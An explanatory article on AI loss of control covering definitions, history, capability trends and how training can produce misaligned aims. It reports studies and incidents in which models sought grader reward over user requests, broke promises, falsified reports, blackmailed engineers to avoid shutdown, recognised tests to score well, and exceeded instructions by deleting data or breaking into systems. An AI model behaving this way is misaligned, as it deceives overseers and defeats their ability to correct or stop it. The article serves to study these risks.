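# Loss of control over AI systems: what it would involve, and how the risk is weighed against the benefits of AI

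## The background: AI agents, alignment and catastrophic risk

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Other definitions are in use. Some researchers think the danger is serious enough to justify slowing or stopping AI development. Others think it is small, or worth running for what AI could do for medicine, science and living standards. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how AI systems are developed and what they can now do.

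### Models, training and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can write an essay, summarise a contract or debug a program, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers write the software that trains and runs the network, but they do not choose the weights, which are set during training. Nearly everything interesting about the model's behaviour depends on these weights.

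Bengio and colleagues divide training into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model means text from across the internet. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned grammar, facts and programming because these help with prediction.

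Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or carries out a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In both cases the score is a proxy for what the developers want, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be the behaviour they intended. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which helps most on problems that need many steps.

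A model on its own takes an input, produces an output and stops. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting, for example by running code or using websites. To make one, developers surround a model with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and a memory and feeds the result of each action back to it. If a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, the agent reads the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times, and nobody approves the individual steps. A user can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues judge that agents carry heightened risks.

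Developers cannot simply look up what an AI agent is trying to do. They often can with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote each rule and another programmer can read it. A neural network's code describes only how to multiply and add. If the trained model has anything like an aim, it lies somewhere in the weights, in a form that no one designed. ("Aim" here means that the system's behaviour tends towards some outcome even when circumstances change. It does not imply consciousness.) Bengio and colleagues call the inner workings of models "poorly understood". Developers therefore infer aims largely from behaviour, but behaviour under test is an imperfect guide because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

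### Alignment and the kinds of harm

Alignment means that an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, its users or society intend. The word also refers to research on how to achieve this. For example, an agent told to make a failing program pass its tests is aligned on that task if it repairs the program, but misaligned if it deletes the tests.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would be better than any human at physics, negotiation and building AI.

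A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The term has no sharp boundary, but a pandemic that killed several hundred million people would clearly qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity can never recover, either because it goes extinct or because its prospects are permanently and drastically reduced. For example, people might survive indefinitely under the rule of machines they could never remove from power. How much worse this is than a catastrophe from which humanity could recover depends heavily on whether people who might live in the future count morally, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from different views on that question.

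AI can contribute to disasters of either size in three ways. The first is misuse, where the system does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. The second is accidents, where the system attempts the task it was given but makes a mistake, as when an agent introduces a fault into a hospital's software. The third is a system acting on aims nobody intended, which a more capable system will pursue more effectively. Restricting access helps against misuse and better engineering helps against accidents, but neither does much about unintended aims.

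These categories can overlap in practice. Someone who steals a model and instructs it to copy itself across the internet has misused it, and may afterwards be no better able to stop it than anyone else. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, classifying both ordinary unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions". They add a category of systemic risks, such as the weakening of human judgment, that arise from widespread use without any single system failing.

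### The history of the idea

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country whose people had destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would evolve beyond human control. The book grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In a talk around 1951, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines could think, he expected them to overtake human abilities before long and at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's novel. In a BBC broadcast in 1951, he raised the idea of switching off the power at strategic moments and described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote". Historians still disagree about how far Turing was joking.

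Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from an existing program that learned to play checkers and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that the designer of such a machine lacks a working understanding of how it reaches its decisions. It also acts faster than people can follow, so they may realise too late that they should have switched it off. A bottle factory instructed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by producing unsaleable bottles. A machine that had learned strategy from war games could win on points at the cost of national survival, if the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted. Wiener therefore advised people to make certain,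 before starting a machine that they cannot easily interrupt, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

This is still the core of the alignment problem, though Wiener imagined people writing the purpose down. Developers of a frontier model instead write down a scoring rule, and training shapes the model's behavior to score well on it. The rule may fail to capture what the developers want, and the trained model may pursue something other than what the rule was meant to reward.

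I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, added the idea of runaway improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw machines that design better machines and thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. The better-known version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the technology site Gizmodo quotes. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, on the condition that it was docile enough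 to tell them how to keep it under control.

One step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine that can improve on itself may not improve by much. If each generation added only half the improvement of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and capability would level off. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Whether its returns shrink or grow remains one of the main points in dispute. Good did not oppose the technology, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

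For decades few people worked on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), written while he was at Oxford, gave what became the standard philosophical argument for worrying about such AI, that high intelligence can go with almost any aim, and that almost any aim gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, related the argument more closely to how AI is engineered. He traced the problem to building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and proposed machines that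 remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them.

The public argument began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 the following spring. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause in developing more powerful systems. In May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.

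The third laureate, Yann LeCun of Meta, publicly disagreed, and no leader of Meta signed. LeCun has argued that even a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire for self-preservation. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) took the split among experts as a sign of great uncertainty and, given the stakes, as reason enough for more research. He conceded that commercial interests and researchers' attachment to their life's work might bias opinion. The statement gave no probability of extinction and did not explain how it would happen. Its signatures are evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, but they don't establish that those people were right.

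### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The usual measure of agents' ability to finish long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and calculates how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert twelve hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

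These figures have risen faster than people close to the work expected. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best model at the time scored about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about twelve, though the set had so few very long tasks that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every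 3.6 months, equivalent to a tenfold increase in a year.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR had assumed, so the correction mostly reduces the apparent early progress and has little effect on the recent progress.

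A more serious limit is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. METR's update also included tasks that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is closer to these tasks than to debugging, which is evidence against Good's intelligence explosion arriving quickly. Yet the same article mentions another METR study, published in November with heavy redactions, which found that AI may already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI with weak judgment can apparently still speed up research a lot while people supply the judgment.

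In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, using evidence published before December 2025, that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and could not carry out multi-day projects independently. Less than a year later, the second claim is out of date and the first needs new arguments to support it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that people have worried about losing control to machines for over 150 years, and argues that policymakers should now address the risk because AI systems have deceived their overseers or resisted shutdown in experiments. Gruetzemacher's proposals are practical, such as automatic cut-outs modelled on stock exchange trading halts. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into outside systems during tests, added cases from outside the laboratory.

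AI agents now work for days on real computers, including the ones companies use to build their next models. Companies have to decide how much access to give these agents, and governments have to decide what to require of the companies, before the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed to the harm that would prove the risk was real.

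## What counts as losing control

If an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers during a test, and nobody wanted it to, whether its developer has lost control of it depends on the definition. Under a bill that two U.S. senators introduced in 2025, the developer has lost control because the agent went beyond the scope its operators intended. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, the developer has not lost control if the agent stops when the test ends, because regaining control was easy.

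Definitions of loss of control still differ on whether people must be unable to regain control, whether the AI must resist, and how capable it must be. This disagreement affects emergency planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response and urged governments to agree on a shared definition.

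### Recovery, resistance and capability

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this wording leaves unclear whether loss of control includes cases where people could eventually regain it, but only at ruinous cost. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes those cases by describing regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher uses the newer wording for incident response, where it fits better because there is little point in planning to regain control if nobody ever can. Five months later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still used "no clear path" in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research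 Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Yoshua Bengio helped to lead both projects, so the difference is probably not a considered disagreement.

Other definitions do not mention recovery. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a broader definition, which Stix and colleagues quote: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, this already covers products on sale, because a model that cheats on a test to get a high score is not reliably following its user. Stix and colleagues reject that reading because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which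 must have a "significant impact on the Union market". They are probably right about what the Code intends, but the definition's wording does not include that limit.

American legislation is even less consistent. *California SB 53* (2025) never defines loss of control, and developers must report it as a "critical safety incident" only when it causes death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53 also lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one route to catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has a nearly identical list of incidents but would count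 any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it causes death or injury. The bill doesn't define the term either.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, has the widest definition of all. It lists seven behaviours, any one of which is enough. They include deviating from rules that operators set, pursuing goals different from theirs, and operating "beyond the scope intended". Only the last item, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful to humanity. An agent that edited a file outside its assigned folder would qualify. This low threshold suits a bill meant to set up a federal testing programme and collect data on how likely incidents are, because near misses are useful data, but it would suit an emergency service badly. Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage "crying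 wolf", which may lead people to dismiss the whole danger as speculative.

None of these definitions strictly requires the AI to resist. Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's means of directing or stopping them, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any system resisting. The wording of Bengio and colleagues could cover both, but a footnote limits their analysis to active loss of control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explicitly include both. They add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI systems might slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence, known as gradual disempowerment. The EU wording does not specify a cause. California's "evading" implies that the model does something to get away. The Hawley–Blumenthal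 bill lists subverting oversight as only one of its seven behaviours, and separately defines "scheming behavior" as deception of designers or operators.

How people define losing control affects what they look for. Tests for deception or sabotage may expose a system that resists its operators, but they would not detect a problem with one that people cannot do without.

None of the definitions requires superintelligence, though Stix and colleagues found some writers who seem to reserve the term "loss of control" for machines more intelligent than people. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that would matter, including deception, persuasion, recognising tests and self-replication, but note that experts do not agree on which combination or level would be enough. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so SB 53 and both congressional bills place duties on developers whose models took more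 than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company can work out that figure before the model exists, but it is a rough guide to the model's abilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control has no such threshold and applies to any AI "model, program, or tool". The EU's approach is closer to California's, since the European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

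### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to make sense of these differences by grading events by severity. In the mildest degree, *deviation*, an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people contain it easily. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In *bounded loss of control*, the damage is great and difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario they cite, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees.

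The grading is based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, including both what the AI might still do and what it has already set in motion. For example, switching off an AI that had released a pathogen would not end the epidemic.

To see where the literature falls on these axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage, which served as the measure of both severity and persistence. For half of the 12 they found a published estimate of the same or a very similar event, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. They then put the results on a logarithmic scale, on which damage of D dollars scores

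100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Damage is scored on a logarithmic scale from 0 for one dollar to 100 for $550 trillion, so each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the threshold at which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event in a 2011 U.S. government risk assessment.

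No scenario fell below that line. Eight counted as bounded: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The other four ended in human extinction and counted as strict. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not refer to small events, including today's AI failures. The evidence for this is thin, because people who write scenarios about the future of AI tend to write about disasters, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were excluded for lack of detail.

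Economic damage also has drawbacks as a measure, some of which Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same figure on both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal, and a brief disaster appears in the same place as a lasting one that costs the same. The measure also leaves out losses that have no price. Permanent rule by machines would count as no damage if people kept getting richer. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. They suggest that later work might measure effects on health or well-being instead, which would better account for deaths and suffering but not obviously for lost freedom.

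An alternative scale, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also measures the state of the controls. At its level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and large-scale harm occurs. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Stix and colleagues likewise call it a "creeping problem", because the moment when people lost control may be hard to identify and the damage may come much later. A scale based on damage would give little warning if the damage came that late.

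### What people would be losing

These definitions mostly leave "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control must be defined before anyone can say what people would lose. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". Wanting the sun to rise, for example, does not put anyone in control of it. On this view people can be in control without having power over AI, as long as they can decide what they want and then get it.

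Chin and colleagues set out four requirements, which can be illustrated with a city whose goal is to keep its residents fed.

- **Setting goals.** The city must be able to choose its goals and change them when circumstances change. It fails if its council cannot agree on anything, or if it goes on pursuing a target that no longer makes sense.
- **A working control loop.** The city has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, again and again until it reaches the goal. Stock figures that arrive a week late break the loop, and so do lorries that will not start.
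- **Enough variety of response.** Cybernetics calls this "requisite variety", the capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A city with a single supply road cannot cope when that road floods, however good its planning. Speed matters too, because an official who reviews orders once a day cannot correct software that places them every second.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of the system must not work against the overall goal or against one another. A purchasing office that cares only about low prices will run down the reserves that emergency planners are trying to build up.

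Now suppose the city's wholesalers let AI agents do their buying. Each agent does what its owner wants, looking for low prices and reacting to the other agents within seconds. Orders swing wildly, the city's stock figures are out of date by the time they arrive, and the shelves empty. The city has lost control of its food supply even though no AI has gained control of it. Chin and colleagues conclude more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause this.

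Writers on AI often move from "people cannot constrain the AI" to "people cannot get what they need" without explaining how one leads to the other. The four requirements indicate where the connection might lie, but they make the definition broad. A drought or a banking crisis can also stop people from reliably achieving their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. This possibility alone is therefore no evidence that AI is unusually dangerous. Who loses control, and at what level, matters more. If a city loses its usual bread supply but can still feed everyone by other means, it has kept control of the goal that matters most.

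### Four hard cases

The table shows how each definition would apply to four hypothetical cases, though some of the entries are interpretations. In the first, an AI copies itself from computer to computer and causes enormous damage before people contain it. In the second, an AI system obeys every order, but the economy depends on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. In the third, a benevolent AI ignores its orders and does only good. In the fourth, a dictator rules by means of AI that obeys perfectly.

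| Definition | Self-spreading AI, eventually contained | Obedient AI nobody dares switch off | Benevolent AI that ignores orders | Dictator with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues (Safety Report) | Yes, if recovery was extremely costly | Only as passive loss of control | Yes, if control is extremely hard to regain | No |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (Singapore Consensus) | Probably | Yes, if people have ceded control | Yes, if there is no clear path back | No |
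| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| European Commission (EU Code) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, above its thresholds for harm | No | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, bounded | Left out | No | No |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for those whose goals it defeats | Yes, if people can no longer change course | Yes, if their choices make no difference | Yes, for everyone but the dictator |

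The self-spreading AI is the easiest case, and the only difficulty is timing. While the AI is spreading, people may see no clear path to regaining control, then learn afterwards that there was one. Under the Singapore wording, the same event can therefore count as loss of control during the crisis but not in hindsight. The phrase "extremely costly" avoids this problem because people can add up the cost once the crisis is over.

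Whether people have lost control of the obedient system depends on what "able" means. The operators have a working off switch, but the consequences of using it would be intolerable. Much the same is true of the electricity grid, yet few people would say that the grid is out of control, since engineers understand it and can rebuild it piece by piece. If people can still judge the AI system's decisions, change its instructions and gradually replace it, they depend on it but have not lost control. If they have lost the skills and institutions needed to do this, the system's obedience is of little use, because nobody knows what to order. Chin and colleagues would describe this as losing the ability to set goals in one domain. The definitions in American law would not cover it, because no model has broken a rule or evaded anyone.

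People could lose control to a benevolent AI without being harmed. SB 53 requires an injury or great damage, and Stix and colleagues consider only negative outcomes, so this case would not count under either definition. It could count under the Safety Report's wording, which has no harm condition. On Chin and colleagues' account, people might get everything they want and still not be in control, because the outcome would be the same whatever they decided. Some would say that these people had lost nothing of value. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by Nyholm (2022) that control is not always good. Self-control usually is, but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. They also report Vacek's (2023) reply that limited yet considerable control over AI is still desirable.

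Nyholm's comparison is strongest if AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established. Even then, it is a better argument against owning and commanding an AI than against being able to stop it, since courts can restrain a dangerous person without owning them. People also have a practical reason to want the power to stop an AI they believe is benevolent. They could be mistaken, or the AI could change, and without that power they would have no way to correct it.

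Because a human remains in charge of the dictator's AI, it falls outside every definition in the table except that of Chin and colleagues. Everyone else's position could still be as bad, and as hard to reverse, as under an AI that no human controlled. On Chin and colleagues' account, control always belongs to somebody in particular, so the population can lose it while the dictator gains it. The more usual definitions treat the concentration of power as a separate danger, which is useful because the two dangers can call for opposite remedies. Making AI systems more obedient reduces the chance that they escape human control, but it also makes them more useful to a dictator, who would no longer need soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders.

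## Misalignment, and why a misaligned system might be put to use

Training can unintentionally produce misaligned AI systems, which lie to developers or ignore their instructions, because different aims can earn the same score. A company may then use such a system because it does not know about the fault or thinks the fault does not matter much.

### How training produces unintended aims

Suppose an internet provider trains a model to handle complaints about broken connections. The provider cannot check every repair, so it scores each conversation by whether the customer clicks "solved" at the end. When the model traces the fault, it repairs the connection and earns the click 60 per cent of the time. When it falsely promises that the connection will recover overnight, 80 per cent of customers click. At first the model makes the false promise in 5 per cent of conversations.

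Assume that each round of training multiplies the odds of the false promise by the ratio of the two success rates, 80/60. After n rounds the odds are

(5/95) × (4/3)ⁿ.

The model then makes the false promise in 48 per cent of conversations after 10 rounds and in 94 per cent after 20. Over the 20 rounds, its average score rises from 61 to 79 per cent, while the share of connections it repairs falls from 57 to 3 per cent. The provider sees only the rising score. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also push the model towards making the false promise.

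Better scoring would fix this example. But a model can also learn the wrong thing from correct scores, if an unintended goal fits all the training cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been there. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Developers can often correct faults like these by varying the training cases, for instance by moving the coin.

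Varying the cases works less well if the model has learned to seek high scores from its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. In one example they selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the user's request. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well however much the cases vary. It might seek the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Either way, until the grader made a mistake or was no longer there, the model would look just like one that does what its developers want.

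### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader, where "belief" means stored information that affects behaviour. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what it has learned the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

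The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that other people wanted the same thing, so a model might have followed the grader simply to be helpful. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

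They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
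|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred it to finish the task. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

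The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew over the training run, whereas the model's responses to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. If later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, all these differences should have grown. Training that rewards cheating had a larger effect. In a separate model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

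All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, since they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

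Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning (RL) make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Training on more kinds of task may favour working out what the grader rewards over learning a separate trick for each kind. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If they divide these among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn a trick suited to each kind. If they divide them among 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 chances per trick, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if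 it is rare at first. A toy model cannot establish how much variety this would take in a real system.

### How far alignment training carries over

Companies also train their models directly to behave well. This would solve most of the problem if models that behaved well in training reliably did so in situations the developers had not thought of.

Misaligned behaviour may arise even when training has not rewarded it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests built around fictional ethical dilemmas, in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas Claude acted as an agent in the tests. They think that in unfamiliar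 situations it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1 per cent.

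The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, using training material that looked quite different. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude gave careful answers based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The quality of the answers mattered. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

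These results are the best evidence here that alignment training can carry over to very different situations. They also show the limits of training on cases that resemble the test. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure without making the models less capable, but success was measured on the same benchmarks Claude had set out to improve.

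Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their results, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues searched for methods that generalized well and reported the ones that worked, whereas Lindsey described what often happens. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own difficulties, so Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to ordinary practice.

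The successful methods also might not work on a reward-seeking model. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped, even when the variation was as small as listing tools the model didn't need. But a reward-seeking model might learn from the same material only that its graders value ethical explanations. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

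### Why a company would use a misaligned system

Misaligned deployment means putting a misaligned system to use, inside or outside the company that built it. This can happen most simply when the system passes its tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about interpretability research at Google DeepMind, discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero for misaligned behaviour because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios resembling the company's blackmail test, so there were at least two reasons to distrust the perfect score.

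Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that the model has recognised a test, but this is becoming harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Tools that read a model's internal activity may help, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

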